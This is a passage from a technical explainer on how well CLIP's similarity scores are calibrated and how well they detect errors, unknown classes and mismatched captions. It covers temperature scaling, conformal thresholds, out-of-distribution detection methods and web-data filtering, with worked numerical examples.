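| 20 | 40% | 10 | 50% | 10 points |

The ECE is 0.5 × 5 + 0.3 × 10 + 0.2 × 10 = 7.5%. Overall, the average confidence (76.5%) exceeds the accuracy (73%) by only 3.5 points, because underconfidence in the last bin partly cancels overconfidence in the other two.

A low ECE doesn't make the confidence useful for finding errors. If a classifier is right 73% of the time and assigns 73% confidence to every image, its ECE is zero, but its confidence can't separate the right answers from the wrong ones.

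The usual remedy for a high ECE is *temperature scaling*, which divides all logits by a number T before the softmax. For CLIP, this means replacing k with k/T. Developers choose the T that minimizes the average of −ln(share) for the right labels on a set of labelled images. A T above 1 makes the model less confident. With T = 2, "wolf" would get 92.4% instead of 99.3% in the two-label list. The order of the labels stays the same, so accuracy doesn't change.

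### How well calibrated is CLIP?

Unmodified CLIP is often well calibrated. *Bridging the Confidence Gap* (Liang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reports an average expected calibration error (ECE) of 4.3% for OpenAI's ViT-B/16 across 11 classification datasets, ranging from 2.0% on ImageNet to 8.2% on photos of textures. The model classified only 23.9% of aircraft photos correctly, but its ECE there was 5.5%, so its average confidence must have been suitably low, between about 18% and 29%.

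Calibration also holds up fairly well on some unusual images. *Respect Your Zero-Shot Uncertainty* (2026) reports an average ECE of 5.0% for the same model on four variants of ImageNet. ECE was 4.9% on sketches and 8.3% on ImageNet-A, a set of photos chosen because they fooled a ResNet-50.

Other versions of CLIP can be much worse calibrated. Tu and colleagues also examined calibration when they compared CLIP with 127 ImageNet-trained models, and found that CLIP models were not consistently better. Earlier praise for CLIP's calibration came mainly from tests of OpenAI's models. CLIP models trained on an 80-million-pair subset of LAION's data were much worse calibrated than ordinary ImageNet classifiers. Even CLIP models with similar accuracy could differ in calibration if their training data differed.

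The choice of prompts also affects calibration. In tests of five OpenAI models, using one prompt template instead of the usual 80 reduced calibration error but also reduced accuracy.

Tu and colleagues fitted the temperature T on half of ImageNet's validation photos, then tested the models on the other half and on several unusual collections. After temperature scaling, the CLIP models became the best calibrated among models of similar accuracy. Scaling also reduced their calibration error on ImageNet-A, where the other models showed no clear improvement.

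### When does one temperature transfer?

Much the same team then studied how closely the images used to fit T must resemble those the model will classify. In *An Empirical Study Into What Matters for Calibrating Vision–Language Models*, Tu, Deng and colleagues (2024) tested 35 image-text models, including versions of CLIP, SigLIP and BLIP. After temperature scaling, these models' average ECE fell to about 5%, while that of ImageNet-trained models rose to about 15%. The rise presumably comes from the unusual test images, since fitting T on ImageNet photos should rarely worsen calibration on similar photos.

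They varied the calibration images in five ways:

| What differed from the test set | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of image | Fitted on photos, tested on sketches | ECE stayed low |
| Label set | Fitted on CIFAR-10's ten categories, tested on ImageNet's categories | Much lower ECE than without scaling |
| Level of detail in the labels | Fitted on "bag", tested on "backpack", or the reverse | Much lower ECE, though not quite as low as with matching labels |
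| Number of images | A few dozen instead of thousands | Little further gain after 40 to 50 images |
| Measured distance between the two sets of images | Near or far | Weak link with ECE, which also depended on how similar the labels were |

Temperature scaling fits only one number, so forty calibration images are enough, even for a task with 1,000 categories where most categories have no calibration image. A temperature fitted with one prompt template also worked with other templates and with descriptions written by a language model.

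This makes it possible to calibrate a model without any labelled photos. Tu and colleagues had GPT-3 describe each category and an image generator draw one picture per category. On four groups of ImageNet sketches, calibrating with these pictures lowered the average ECE from 17% to 7%. It worked less well on one group of living things, where the ECE was still 12%.

One temperature therefore seems to transfer well between tasks as long as the model stays the same. It corrects a general tendency to be too confident or not confident enough, which apparently varies less between tasks than accuracy does. But if a model is overconfident about drawings and underconfident about photos, a temperature that corrects one will make the other worse.

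### Fine-tuning breaks the calibration

Developers often adapt CLIP by *prompt tuning*. They replace the words "a photo of a" with vectors, train those vectors on a few labelled images, and leave the rest of the model unchanged. *Open-Vocabulary Calibration for Fine-tuned CLIP* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested tuned models on the categories they had learned from, the *base classes*, and on the same dataset's other categories, the *new classes*. The models tended to be underconfident on base classes and overconfident on new ones.

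These are the calibration errors on ImageNet for one tuning method, ProDA:

| Model | ECE on base classes | ECE on new classes |
|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 3.6% | 2.1% |
| Tuned | 4.8% | 1.6% |
| Tuned, with a temperature fitted on the base classes | 1.9% | 3.9% |

Temperature scaling corrected the tuned model's calibration on the base classes but more than doubled its calibration error on the new ones. The model was underconfident on the base classes, so the fitted temperature raised its confidence on all classes, including new ones that didn't need it.

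Wang and colleagues trace the overconfidence to the text embeddings. After tuning, the embeddings of new class names often lie far from those of the base classes, and the further away a name is, the more confident the model tends to be. Their method, *Distance-Aware Calibration*, corrects the confidence according to this drift. The *proximity* of a new class is e^−d, where d is the average distance from its text embedding to the nearest base-class embeddings. The correction then multiplies k by

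γ = proximity after tuning / proximity before tuning

If tuning lowers a class's proximity from 0.50 to 0.40, γ is 0.8, and k drops from 100 to 80 for images that the model assigns to that class. If there are two labels and their cosines differ by 0.03, the confidence falls from 95% to 92%. The top label stays the same. The calculation needs only the class names, so it works for classes without labelled images.

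Across 11 datasets, the correction cut the average ECE on new classes from 13.8% to 7.0% for a tuning method called CoOp. For KgCoOp, whose ECE was already low, it made almost no difference (4.36% to 4.32%). The correction is mostly useful when tuning has made calibration much worse.

*Test-time prompt tuning* adapts the prompt separately to each image, without labels. It creates many altered copies of the image and adjusts the prompt to make the model's average prediction over a selection of them more confident. In Liang and colleagues' experiments, this raised average accuracy on the 11 datasets from 64.0% to 65.2%, but it also raised the ECE from 4.3% to 11.3%.

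Since accuracy had barely changed, they used the original model's confidence as a guide. For each image, their method chooses a temperature that brings the tuned model's confidence close to the original's on altered copies of that image. This brought the ECE back down to 4.3% and kept the gain in accuracy. The method needs no labelled images, but it relies on the original model being well calibrated, and not every version of CLIP is.

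Ordinary temperature scaling did less well on the ImageNet variants. According to *Respect Your Zero-Shot Uncertainty*, test-time tuning raised the average ECE there from 5.0% to 12.1%, and temperature scaling reduced it only to 6.7%. A developer who tunes a model should therefore measure its calibration again, including on categories that weren't part of the tuning.

### Predicting individual errors

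Sending doubtful predictions to a human reviewer requires a confidence score that is higher for right predictions than for wrong ones. Temperature scaling hardly helps, because it changes the confidence of all predictions in much the same way. In *ViLU*, Lafon, Karmim and colleagues found that it raised the average AUROC for telling right predictions from wrong ones only from 81.8% to 82.0%.

Three methods from 2025 add information that the softmax confidence lacks. All of them need labelled images.

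Dong, Liu and colleagues (2025) present TrustVLM, which compares the image with other images, in *To Trust Or Not To Trust Your Vision-Language Model's Prediction*. The method averages the embeddings of 16 labelled photos per category to get a *prototype*. If CLIP labels an image "seaplane", TrustVLM adds the cosine between the image and the seaplane prototype to the softmax confidence. A dog that CLIP has mistaken for a seaplane should get a low cosine. The embeddings can come from a model other than CLIP, and DINOv2 gave the best results.

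ViLU trains a small network to predict whether CLIP's answer is wrong. The network receives the embeddings of the image and the chosen label, along with a weighted mix of all the labels' embeddings. The mix gives the network information about the alternatives, such as "Siberian husky" when CLIP chose "Eskimo dog".

The third method models how the images in each category vary. *Intra-Class Probabilistic Embeddings for Uncertainty Estimation in Vision-Language Models* (Lin, Haghighat and colleagues, 2025) reduces each image embedding to 128 numbers and fits a multidimensional bell curve to each category. An image that is unusual for its predicted category gets a lower confidence. A prototype records only the centre of a category, so it can't be used to judge whether a given distance from that centre is normal.

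The table gives each method's AUROC for detecting errors, after that of plain softmax confidence in the same experiment:

| Method | ImageNet | Flowers | Textures | Satellite images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TrustVLM | 81.0% → 83.4% | 85.9% → 95.1% | 79.8% → 88.6% | 76.4% → 85.5% |
| ViLU | 80.8% → 89.5% | 86.6% → 98.7% | 77.4% → 93.8% | 64.1% → 98.8% |
| Class-wise bell curves | 80.7% → 87.5% | 86.3% → 97.6% | 77.0% → 91.1% | 63.3% → 96.4% |

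Averaged over ten datasets, TrustVLM raised the AUROC from 82.2% to 87.0%. With the threshold set to accept 95% of correct predictions, the share of wrong predictions accepted fell from 70% to 54%. ViLU raised the average AUROC on its 13 datasets from 81.8% to 93.2%, and the share of wrong predictions accepted at the same 95% setting fell from 71% to 30%. The two sets of results aren't directly comparable, because TrustVLM used a different version of CLIP and far fewer labelled images than ViLU.

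The huge gains on satellite images make sense because CLIP's main problem there is connecting the images with the right words. A network trained on labelled satellite images can learn the right categories and detect when CLIP's label is different. Someone who has labelled images might prefer to use them to correct CLIP's predictions. When Dong and colleagues also used their prototypes for classification, average accuracy rose from 63.6% to 76.3%. The AUROC for finding the remaining errors was then 84.3%, lower than before, but there were fewer errors to find.

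The gains are smaller when the labelled images come from outside the dataset being tested. Lafon and colleagues trained ViLU on 12 million captioned web images and tested it on 12 other datasets. On average, ViLU accepted 68.6% of the errors, compared with 70.5% for softmax confidence. The paper describes ViLU as better on all 12 datasets, but in its own results ViLU did worse on four. On car models, ViLU accepted 84% of the errors, compared with 73% for softmax confidence.

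Lin and colleagues fitted their bell curves on ImageNet photos and tested them on other collections. On newly collected photos of the same categories, their method's AUROC was 86.2%, compared with 81.3% for softmax confidence. But on ImageNet-A it was 68.8%, compared with 76.1% for softmax confidence and 64.3% for TrustVLM. Dong and colleagues, who also used prototypes from ordinary ImageNet photos, report better results for TrustVLM across the ImageNet variants as a group. Before relying on any of these methods for images as difficult as ImageNet-A's, it seems safer to compare the method with plain softmax confidence.

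### A probability for a single pair

None of these methods gives the probability that one caption matches one image. The simplest way to get it is *logistic calibration*. A developer collects pairs, has people mark each as right or wrong, and fits two numbers, a and b:

P(match) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a·cos + b))

This is also known as Platt scaling, and Tu and colleagues describe temperature scaling as its single-parameter variant. Scoring a single pair requires b because the overall level of CLIP's cosines is arbitrary. Without b, every positive cosine would get a probability above 50%, and CLIP's cosines are nearly always positive. The formula has the same form as SigLIP's sigmoid, but here a and b are fitted to the kinds of right and wrong pairs the detector will judge.

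Suppose the fit gives a = 50 and b = −12.5. A cosine of 0.20 then means a 7.6% chance of a match, 0.25 means 50%, and 0.30 means 92.4%.

Like SigLIP's output, these probabilities depend on how common wrong pairs are. If half of the labelled pairs were wrong but only one in 20 will be wrong in use, the developer has to add ln 19, or about 2.9, to b. This raises the probability that a pair with a cosine of 0.20 is right from 7.6% to 61%. The correction works as long as the right and wrong pairs seen in use are otherwise like the labelled ones.

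Logistic calibration can't improve the order of the scores. If a half-true caption has a higher cosine than the correct one, it also gets a higher probability. The fit also doesn't correct for differences between kinds of images. In the invented table of photographs and drawings near the start, the right caption for the horse sketch had a cosine of 0.24 and the wrong caption for the dog photo had 0.27. The formula with a = 50 and b = −12.5 gives them probabilities of 38% and 73%. A developer could fit separate numbers for drawings, or subtract each image's baseline first, but would need labelled drawings to check the result.

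### A threshold with a guaranteed error rate

Some users need only a limit on how often a detector is wrong, not a probability for every pair. *Conformal risk control* sets a threshold that keeps a chosen error rate below a target, with a stated level of certainty. *A Conformal Risk Control Framework for Granular Word Assessment and Uncertainty Calibration* (Gomes, Martins and Zerva, 2025) applies it to CLIPScore to find wrong words in captions.

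Their method first hides random patches of the image and random words of the caption, such as nouns, verbs and adjectives, and computes a CLIPScore for each combination. Ten versions of the image and ten of the caption would give 100 scores. If the score tends to rise when a word is hidden, that word probably doesn't fit the image. For example, if a photo of a dog on a beach is captioned "a cat on a beach", hiding "cat" should raise the score and hiding "beach" should lower it. The average change gives each word an error score, and the detector flags every word whose error score exceeds a threshold.

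To choose the threshold, the method uses captions in which the wrong words are already known:

1. For each possible threshold, compute the error rate on these captions. In the main test, this was the *false discovery rate*, the share of flagged words that are in fact correct.
2. Add a safety margin, because the rate in a sample can be lower than the true rate by luck.
3. Choose the lowest threshold for which the rate plus the margin stays within the target, there and at every higher threshold.

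The margin depends on the number of labelled examples, n. One simple formula gives a margin of √(ln 10 / 2n) for 90% certainty. With 1,000 examples, that is 3.4 percentage points, so guaranteeing a rate of at most 20% requires a measured rate of 16.6% or less. With 50 examples, the margin is 15 points, which is too large for a useful guarantee of this kind, although 50 examples may be enough to fit a temperature. Gomes and colleagues use a more complicated formula that gives smaller margins.

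The first test used captions in which one noun had been replaced by a similar one. With a target of 20%, the false discovery rate on new captions was 20.2% for a ViT-B/32 model and 19.8% for the larger ViT-H/14. Over nine targets from 10% to 50%, the smaller model's rate exceeded the target every time, but by at most 0.3 points. On a second collection, of prompts for image generators, the method limited the share of correct words it flagged, and this share exceeded four of the nine targets, by up to 1.8 points. Such small excesses matter little in practice, but someone with a strict limit should set the target somewhat lower.

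A detector can keep this error rate low and still miss many wrong words, because one that flagged almost nothing could also meet the target. At the 20% target, the detector located the wrong word in 40% of the altered captions with the smaller model and 51% with the larger one.

The guarantee applies to which words are flagged, not to whether a whole caption matches its image. With enough labelled image-caption pairs, a developer could use the same procedure to set a threshold for whole pairs, for example to limit the share of correct captions that a detector rejects.

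Gomes and colleagues also used the many scores to estimate how uncertain a CLIPScore is. A wider spread among them should mean that the CLIPScore is more likely to disagree with human ratings. On one collection of rated captions, the correlation between spread and disagreement was 0.22 for the smaller model, and calibration raised it to 0.36. On Flickr8K-Expert, it rose from 0.03 to 0.13. The resulting intervals indicate which scores are less trustworthy, but they have no stated probability of containing the human rating.

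All these guarantees assume that new data resemble the labelled data. The safety margin accounts for chance variation in the sample, but not for changes in what people submit. Gomes and colleagues say the guarantee tolerates slight differences but not a severe shift. When they kept the threshold from the first test and switched to captions that mention many unfamiliar objects, the smaller model's false discovery rate was 18.6%, still within the 20% target. But the threshold can be wrong when caption length changes. A threshold chosen on long captions is too high for short ones, so the detector flags too few words, and one chosen on short captions is too low for long ones.

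A severe shift in the inputs can push the error rate far above the promised one. Suppose correct captions for photos have an average cosine similarity of 0.31 with a standard deviation of 0.026, and a developer promises to reject at most 10% of them. If the scores follow a bell curve, a threshold of about 0.277 achieves this, ignoring the safety margin. If users then start uploading drawings, whose correct captions average 0.24 with the same spread, the detector rejects about 92% of those captions. When one upload in ten is a drawing, it rejects about 18% of all correct captions, and the developer won't notice unless someone labels a sample of the new uploads.

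## Can the score tell when an image belongs to none of the known classes?

A CLIP classifier with the labels "dog", "cat" and "horse" assigns one of them to a photo of a teapot, because those are its only possible outputs. A detector of unknown classes should reject the photo. The developer of such a detector has the list of known classes, but usually has no examples of the other images people might upload.

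Researchers call this task *out-of-distribution detection*, a confusing name when the model is CLIP. *Delving into Out-of-Distribution Detection with Vision-Language Representations* (Ming, Cai and colleagues, 2022) defines an image as "unknown" if its class is not on the user's list, whatever CLIP saw in training. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection and Beyond in Vision Language Model Era*, a 2024 survey, also treats being off the list as unrelated to being absent from the training data. The teapot is unknown by this definition, although CLIP has presumably seen thousands of teapots. An input can also be unknown because the encoder has rarely seen anything like it, as with handwritten digits. Most detectors target the first kind of unknown input, and success at detecting it is weak evidence that they can detect the second.

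### Maximum concept matching

Ming and colleagues' method, *maximum concept matching* (MCM), needs no training:

1. Write each known class into a prompt such as "this is a photo of a dog" and embed it.
2. Compute the cosine between the image and each prompt.
3. Apply a softmax to the cosines with a temperature τ of 1, where CLIP itself uses about 0.01.
4. Take the largest share as the score, and reject the image if the score is below a threshold.

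For an image with cosines c₁ to c_K, the score is

MCM = maxᵢ e^(cᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ e^(cⱼ/τ)

Ming and colleagues observed that an unknown image tends to have similar cosines with all the known classes, while a known image usually has one that stands out. These invented cosines show why that helps:

| Image | On the list? | "dog" | "cat" | "horse" | MCM score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photo of a dog | Yes | 0.31 | 0.22 | 0.21 | 35.5% |
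| Sketch of a dog | Yes | 0.24 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 35.0% |
| Photo of a teapot | No | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.23 | 33.7% |
| Photo of a wolf | No | 0.28 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 35.1% |

The teapot's highest cosine is above the sketch's, so no threshold on the raw cosine accepts both dogs and rejects the teapot, but an MCM threshold of 34.5% does. The wolf scores higher than the sketch on both measures because it looks like a dog.

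The MCM scores are close together because a temperature of 1 barely stretches the cosines. De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues (2026), in *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus*, show that the score is then almost exactly

(1 + highest cosine − average cosine) / K

So MCM mostly measures how much higher the best class scores than the average class. Ming and colleagues got similar results with temperatures from 0.5 to 100.

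### Results on the original benchmarks

Besides AUROC, researchers report the *false positive rate at 95% recall* (FPR95). They set the threshold so that the detector accepts 95% of the known images, then measure the share of unknown images it accepts. Random scores would give an FPR95 of 95%.

Ming and colleagues tested CLIP's ViT-B/16 with unknown images from four collections, which show plants, scenes and textures:

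| Known classes | MCM, AUROC | MCM, FPR95 | Highest raw cosine, FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car models | 99.89% | 0.08% | 0.07% |
| Cat and dog breeds | 99.62% | 1.70% | 0.14% |
| Dishes | 99.43% | 1.86% | 2.37% |
| 20 ImageNet categories | 99.32% | 2.60% | 13.93% |
| All 1,000 ImageNet categories | 90.77% | 42.74% | 69.08% |

The softmax helps a lot on the varied ImageNet lists, but the raw cosine is slightly better for breeds. Even with the softmax, the detector accepts 43% of the unknown images when the list covers all of ImageNet. The larger ViT-L/14 lowers this to 38%.

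For a harder test, Ming and colleagues used ten ImageNet categories as the known classes and 20 related ones as the unknowns. They compared MCM with the *Mahalanobis score*, which uses only image embeddings and measures how far an image lies from the average embedding of each class, adjusting for how widely the embeddings vary in each direction. MCM reached an AUROC of 98.7%, which was 13.1 points higher than the Mahalanobis score's 85.6%. When they swapped the known and unknown classes, MCM's lead was 8.2 points. The test is easier than it sounds because, although the unknowns include a zebra, which resembles the horse among the known classes, they also include starfish and balloons, which resemble none of the ten.

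The choice of temperature matters more than these results suggest. De la Jara and colleagues also tested plain softmax confidence, which uses CLIP's own temperature. With 200 bird species as the known classes, it had an FPR95 of 77%, compared with 23% for MCM. This is probably because a photo of a warbler fits several warbler names almost equally well, so none of them gets a large share of the probability. MCM compares the best name with the average of all 200, so a few similar names affect its score less.

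### Adding words for everything else

If the list had included "teapot", the teapot would have been easy to catch. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Label Guided OOD Detection with Pretrained Vision-Language Models*, therefore add about 10,000 *negative labels*, which are words for things outside the list. Their method, NegLabel, takes nouns and adjectives from WordNet, a large lexical database, and keeps those whose text embeddings are furthest from the known labels. The score is the known labels' share of the total:

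NegLabel = Σ e^(k·c) over known labels / Σ e^(k·c) over known and negative labels

Suppose "teapot" is the only negative label and k = 100. If the teapot photo's cosine with that label is 0.30, the known labels' share falls to 1%. If the dog sketch's cosine with it is 0.15, their share stays above 99.9%. NegLabel splits its negative labels into groups and averages the groups' scores, which limits the effect of a negative label that happens to fit a known image.

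Some negative labels do fit images of known classes. *NegRefine* (2025) points out that a negative label can be a subcategory of a known class. If "dog" is on the list of known classes and "dalmatian" is a negative label, CLIP will tend to score a photo of a dalmatian higher on the more specific word, and the detector will reject the photo. NegLabel's selection rule allows this because it ignores the closest 5% of known labels when it measures a word's distance from the list. With 1,000 known classes, a word can be very close to as many as 50 of them and still count as distant.

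*Debiased Negative Mining Improves Out-of-distribution Detection with Pre-trained Vision-Language Models* (Peng, Lu and colleagues, 2026) corrects for such words statistically. It treats the word list as a mixture of words that relate to the known classes and words that don't, estimates how much the related words contribute to the total, and subtracts that amount. *NegAS* (2026), which detects individual objects within images, finds that many words mined from WordNet are meaningless and has a language model write the negative labels instead.

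NegLabel's performance depends heavily on its word list. When Peng and colleagues replaced WordNet with a list of common English words, NegLabel's FPR95 on plant photos rose from 1.9% to 65.4%. Its average FPR95 over the four collections rose to 48.1%, worse than the 43.9% for MCM, which uses no extra words. WordNet contains the names of many plants, and a list of common words presumably has few.

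### Using a few labelled images

*Few-shot* detectors use a handful of labelled images per known class. Saito, Ogata and Hiroi (2026), in *GP-Adapter*, leave CLIP unchanged and fit Gaussian processes, statistical models that give each prediction a variance. The variance is low near the labelled examples and high far from them. A known image should be close to the examples of one class and far from the others, so its variances differ widely between classes. An unknown image should be far from all of them. The score is

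top softmax share × (1 + (v_max − v_min) / (v_max + v_min))

where v_max and v_min are the highest and lowest variances. If a known image's variances range from 0.1 to 0.9, the factor is 1.8. If an unknown image's range from 0.8 to 0.9, it is only 1.06.

GP-Adapter was about as good as MCM with one to four images per class and began to beat it with eight. It also works together with LoCoOp, which tunes the prompts and pushes them away from the background parts of the labelled images. These are results on ImageNet with the same four collections of unknowns:

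| Method | Needed besides the class names | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCM | Nothing | 90.8% | 43.9% |
| NegLabel | WordNet | 94.2% | 25.4% |
| Peng and colleagues' correction | WordNet | 94.5% | 22.4% |
| NegPrompt, which learns negative prompts | Labelled images | 94.8% | 23.0% |
| GP-Adapter | 16 images per class | 92.1% | 36.0% |
| LoCoOp | 16 images per class | 92.9% | 33.4% |
| GP-Adapter with LoCoOp | 16 images per class | 93.6% | 30.2% |

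The first four rows come from Peng and colleagues and the last three from Saito and colleagues. The two groups reported almost the same figures for MCM. NegLabel uses no labelled photos, yet it does better than GP-Adapter, which uses 16 per class, or 16,000 in total. The averages hide large differences between types of unknown image. Peng and colleagues' method wrongly accepts 1.8% of the plant photos as known classes, but 38.7% of the textures.

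### Unknown classes that resemble known ones

Plants and textures are easy unknowns for a list made up mostly of animals and objects. Noda, Miyai and colleagues (2025), in *A Benchmark and Evaluation for Real-World Out-of-Distribution Detection*, built harder tests. One splits ImageNet's categories into 500 known and 500 unknown ones so that close relatives end up on opposite sides. A dalmatian, for example, is known and a Great Pyrenees is unknown. Another adds shifted images, such as drawings and corrupted photos, to both sides. Two more use animals from camera traps and land use in satellite images. The table gives the AUROC:

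| Unknowns | MCM | NegLabel | CLIPN | LoCoOp | NegPrompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distant, from other collections | 90.5% | 94.8% | 93.8% | 93.5% | 92.7% |
| Close, from other collections | 63.7% | 70.4% | 82.5% | 67.8% | 76.9% |
| Related ImageNet categories | 74.3% | 72.2% | 77.1% | 73.7% | 81.0% |
| Related categories, with shifted images | 68.8% | 68.5% | 69.8% | 68.4% | 75.1% |
| Camera-trap animals | 76.4% | 78.7% | 61.6% | 65.5% | 57.6% |
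| Satellite images | 52.8% | 53.7% | 55.9% | 56.0% | 56.3% |

(CLIPN trains a second text encoder to represent "no".)

NegLabel has the best result in the first row but falls slightly behind MCM on related categories. That makes sense, since it uses words far from the known labels as its negative labels. "Great Pyrenees" is probably too close to the many dog breeds on the list to become one.

De la Jara and colleagues measured MCM's FPR95 on two collections of close unknowns and got 79.9% and 88.7%. Suppose users upload 1,000 photos, 100 of which show unknown classes, and the detector accepts 95% of the known ones. At an FPR95 of 88.7%, it rejects about 11 of the unknown photos and 45 of the known ones, so about four out of five rejections are mistakes.

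### Shifted images and misleading backgrounds

A drawing of a known object should still count as known. When Peng and colleagues replaced the ordinary ImageNet photos with the renditions in ImageNet-R, MCM's FPR95 rose from 43.9% to 76.7%. With the difficult photos in ImageNet-A, it was 80.9%. NegLabel's FPR95 was much lower, at 20.6% on ImageNet-R and 43.2% on ImageNet-A, and Peng and colleagues' own method was lower still, at 18.4% and 38.7%.

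But this test still used the distant unknowns. When Noda and colleagues combined shifted images with closely related unknowns, NegLabel was no better than MCM. Adding the shifted images reduced the accuracy of all nine methods they tested. The few-shot methods tended to lose more, probably because they had learned from ordinary photos.

Misleading backgrounds caused fewer errors for MCM than for a fine-tuned CLIP classifier in the one test that Ming and colleagues ran. The known images were birds placed on backgrounds of land or water, and the unknown ones were similar backgrounds with no bird. MCM accepted 5.9% of the empty backgrounds as known, compared with 39.6% for the softmax confidence of the classifier, which had learned to associate the backgrounds with birds. The Mahalanobis score accepted only 2.2%, so adding text was no advantage here. The test also doesn't show whether a detector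 rejects a known animal in an unusual place.

### Satellite images and other specialist domains

On satellite images, none of the methods in Noda and colleagues' test did much better than guessing. CLIP classified only about 20% of the known satellite images correctly, so its scores provided little basis for detecting images that belonged to none of the classes. But better classification doesn't guarantee better detection. On one set of camera-trap photos, LoCoOp raised accuracy from 7.6% to 45.4%, but its AUROC for unknown animals was 11 points below MCM's. Accuracy is a better guide to detection among untuned models. Tu and colleagues found that among CLIP models trained on data from the same source, those with higher ImageNet accuracy were also better at detecting unknowns with MCM.

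De la Jara and colleagues tested detectors on 17 datasets of known classes. The table shows the FPR95 on six of them:

| Known classes | MCM | Highest raw cosine | Mahalanobis | NegLabel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 61% | 75% | 96% | 47% |
| Bird species | 23% | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| Satellite images (EuroSAT) | 98% | 61% | 0% | 38% |
| Quick line drawings | 97% | 40% | 0% | 45% |
| Small photos (CIFAR-100) | 83% | 65% | 39% | 89% |
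| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 32% | 24% | 0% | 70% |

All seven detectors tested exceeded 80% on at least one dataset, so the one that performs best on ImageNet can perform very poorly on others. The best detector also often changed with the image-text model.

The zeros for satellite images and line drawings are less impressive than they look because the unknowns were mostly ordinary photos. The Mahalanobis score only had to separate a satellite image or a drawing from a photo, which is much easier than separating one type of land use from another, as in Noda and colleagues' test. De la Jara and colleagues also didn't remove every unknown photo that might belong to a known class, which could make some of the other results look worse than they should.

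MCM fails on EuroSAT because its softmax discards the overall level of the cosines. No land-use label matches a satellite image much better than the others do, so these known images get low scores. In a run with all the images, the AUROC was 20%, so an unknown photo usually scored higher than a satellite image. For bird species, the overall level does separate known from unknown images, because bird photos have high cosines with bird names in general.

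De la Jara and colleagues therefore combine three measures: the detector's original score, the level of the best match, and how far that match stands out. They convert each one to a percentile among 1,000 unlabelled known images and use the lowest percentile as the new score, so an image must look normal on all three to pass. This lowered MCM's average FPR95 on their five main tasks from 42.6% to 30.5%, and on EuroSAT from 99.6% to 65.0%, which is still too high to be useful. With SigLIP 2 on ImageNet, however, it raised MCM's FPR95 from 52.1% to 58.5%.

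### Were the unknown images really unseen?

Benchmarks for ordinary classifiers could use categories that were absent from the training data. *OODBench* (2026) argues that this absence can no longer be assumed for image-text models. CLIP's training data surely included plants, so rejecting a plant photo because "plant" isn't one of the known classes shows that CLIP can recognise plants, not that it can detect something new to it.

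*Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) fine-tuned CLIP with 15 million Flickr photos as examples of unknown images. CLIP had already trained on those photos, and the paper suggests that pushing them away from the known classes damaged its embeddings.

Images that a benchmark counts as unknown can belong to a known class. De la Jara and colleagues found the same photo of an igloo in ImageNet's validation set, where it counts as known, and in the Places collection, where it counts as unknown. They confirmed only this one duplicate, so it doesn't show that the problem is common.

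Handwritten digits were very rare in CLIP's training data, so they allow a rough test of the second sense of "unknown". With the ten CIFAR-10 categories as the known classes, MCM accepted only 0.8% of the digits. With the 100 categories of CIFAR-100, it accepted 61.8%, and with SigLIP 2 instead of CLIP it accepted all of them. The digits were equally unfamiliar to CLIP in both tests, so MCM doesn't reliably measure how unfamiliar an image is. *What Remains OOD?* (2026) approaches the second sense more directly by looking for concepts that the models recognise poorly. It tested 37 image-text models and variants and found widespread difficulties.

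### Moving a threshold to another dataset

An MCM threshold can fail when the list of classes changes. With K classes, the score can't fall below 1/K and is usually only slightly higher. In the three-class example, adding the label "rabbit" with a cosine of 0.21 would lower the dog photo's score from 35.5% to about 27%, below the 34.5% threshold, so the photo would be rejected. Using the highest cosine minus the average avoids the division by K, but a longer list still gives an unknown image more chances to match something.

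Thresholds on the raw cosine don't have this floor, but a threshold that works for some classes can fail for others, because the cosines between a class name and its own images vary from class to class. *LLM meets Vision-Language Models for Zero-Shot One-Class Classification* (2024) chose the single threshold that worked best on average over 1,000 tasks made from ImageNet. That threshold was a reasonable starting point for some other tasks and failed on others. *Noisy Test-Time Adaptation in Vision-Language Models* (2025) compared fixed thresholds from 0.1 to 0.9 with one that adapts to each dataset, using six datasets of known classes. For unmodified CLIP, the adaptive threshold was more accurate on average than every fixed one.

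FPR95 doesn't reveal this problem because researchers usually set a new threshold for each dataset, using the test images. MCM's 76.7% on ImageNet-R comes from a threshold low enough to accept 95% of the renditions. A developer who had set the threshold on photos would probably accept fewer unknown images but reject many more drawings of known objects.

A developer can reset the threshold with just a sample of known images from the new source, without labeling them by class. But the developer can use this sample only to control how many known images the detector rejects. Estimating how many unknown images it will accept requires examples of the unknown things people upload, including those that look most like the known classes.

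## How well does the score detect mismatched captions and unwanted content?

As a detector, CLIP is probably used most to clean web data for training other models. Many images on web pages come with a short description, the *alt-text*, for people who can't see them, but the text is often useless. *Who's in and who's out?* (Hong, Kohno and colleagues, 2024) cites a survey of the home pages of a million popular websites, where 10.9% of the images with alt-text had uninformative text, such as "blank". Other alt-texts are lists of keywords for search engines. A CLIP filter discards every image-text pair whose cosine similarity is below a threshold.

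### Cleaning web data

LAION took its images from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. *LAION-400M* (2021) discarded pairs with a cosine similarity below 0.30, a threshold chosen by looking at examples. *LAION-5B* (Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues, 2022) used thresholds of 0.28 for English texts and 0.26 for all other texts, which it scored with a multilingual version of CLIP. This filter removed about 90% of 50 billion images.

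These thresholds are close to the scores of correct captions. In the earlier example of photos and drawings, a threshold of 0.28 would reject 12% of the correct captions for photos and 94% of those for drawings. A threshold of 0.30 would reject 35% of those for photos. Schuhmann and colleagues expected both false positives and false negatives, partly because they had to use the small ViT-B/32 model, as OpenAI hadn't released the larger ones when they started.

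Losing correct captions matters less when filtering training data than in most uses, because the web has plenty more. The main concern is how well a model trained on the remaining pairs performs. *DataComp* (Gadre, Ilharco and colleagues, 2023) measured this by training CLIP models on different selections from one pool of 12.8 billion pairs, using the same code and the same amount of computation. Training repeated the smaller selections several times.

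| Pairs kept | Number of pairs | ImageNet accuracy | Average on search tests | Average over 38 tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 12.8 billion | 72.3% | 56.9% | 62.1% |
| English text and a cosine above 0.28 (LAION's rule) | 1.3 billion | 75.5% | 62.0% | 63.6% |
| The 30% with the highest cosines | 3.8 billion | 76.4% | 58.8% | 65.0% |
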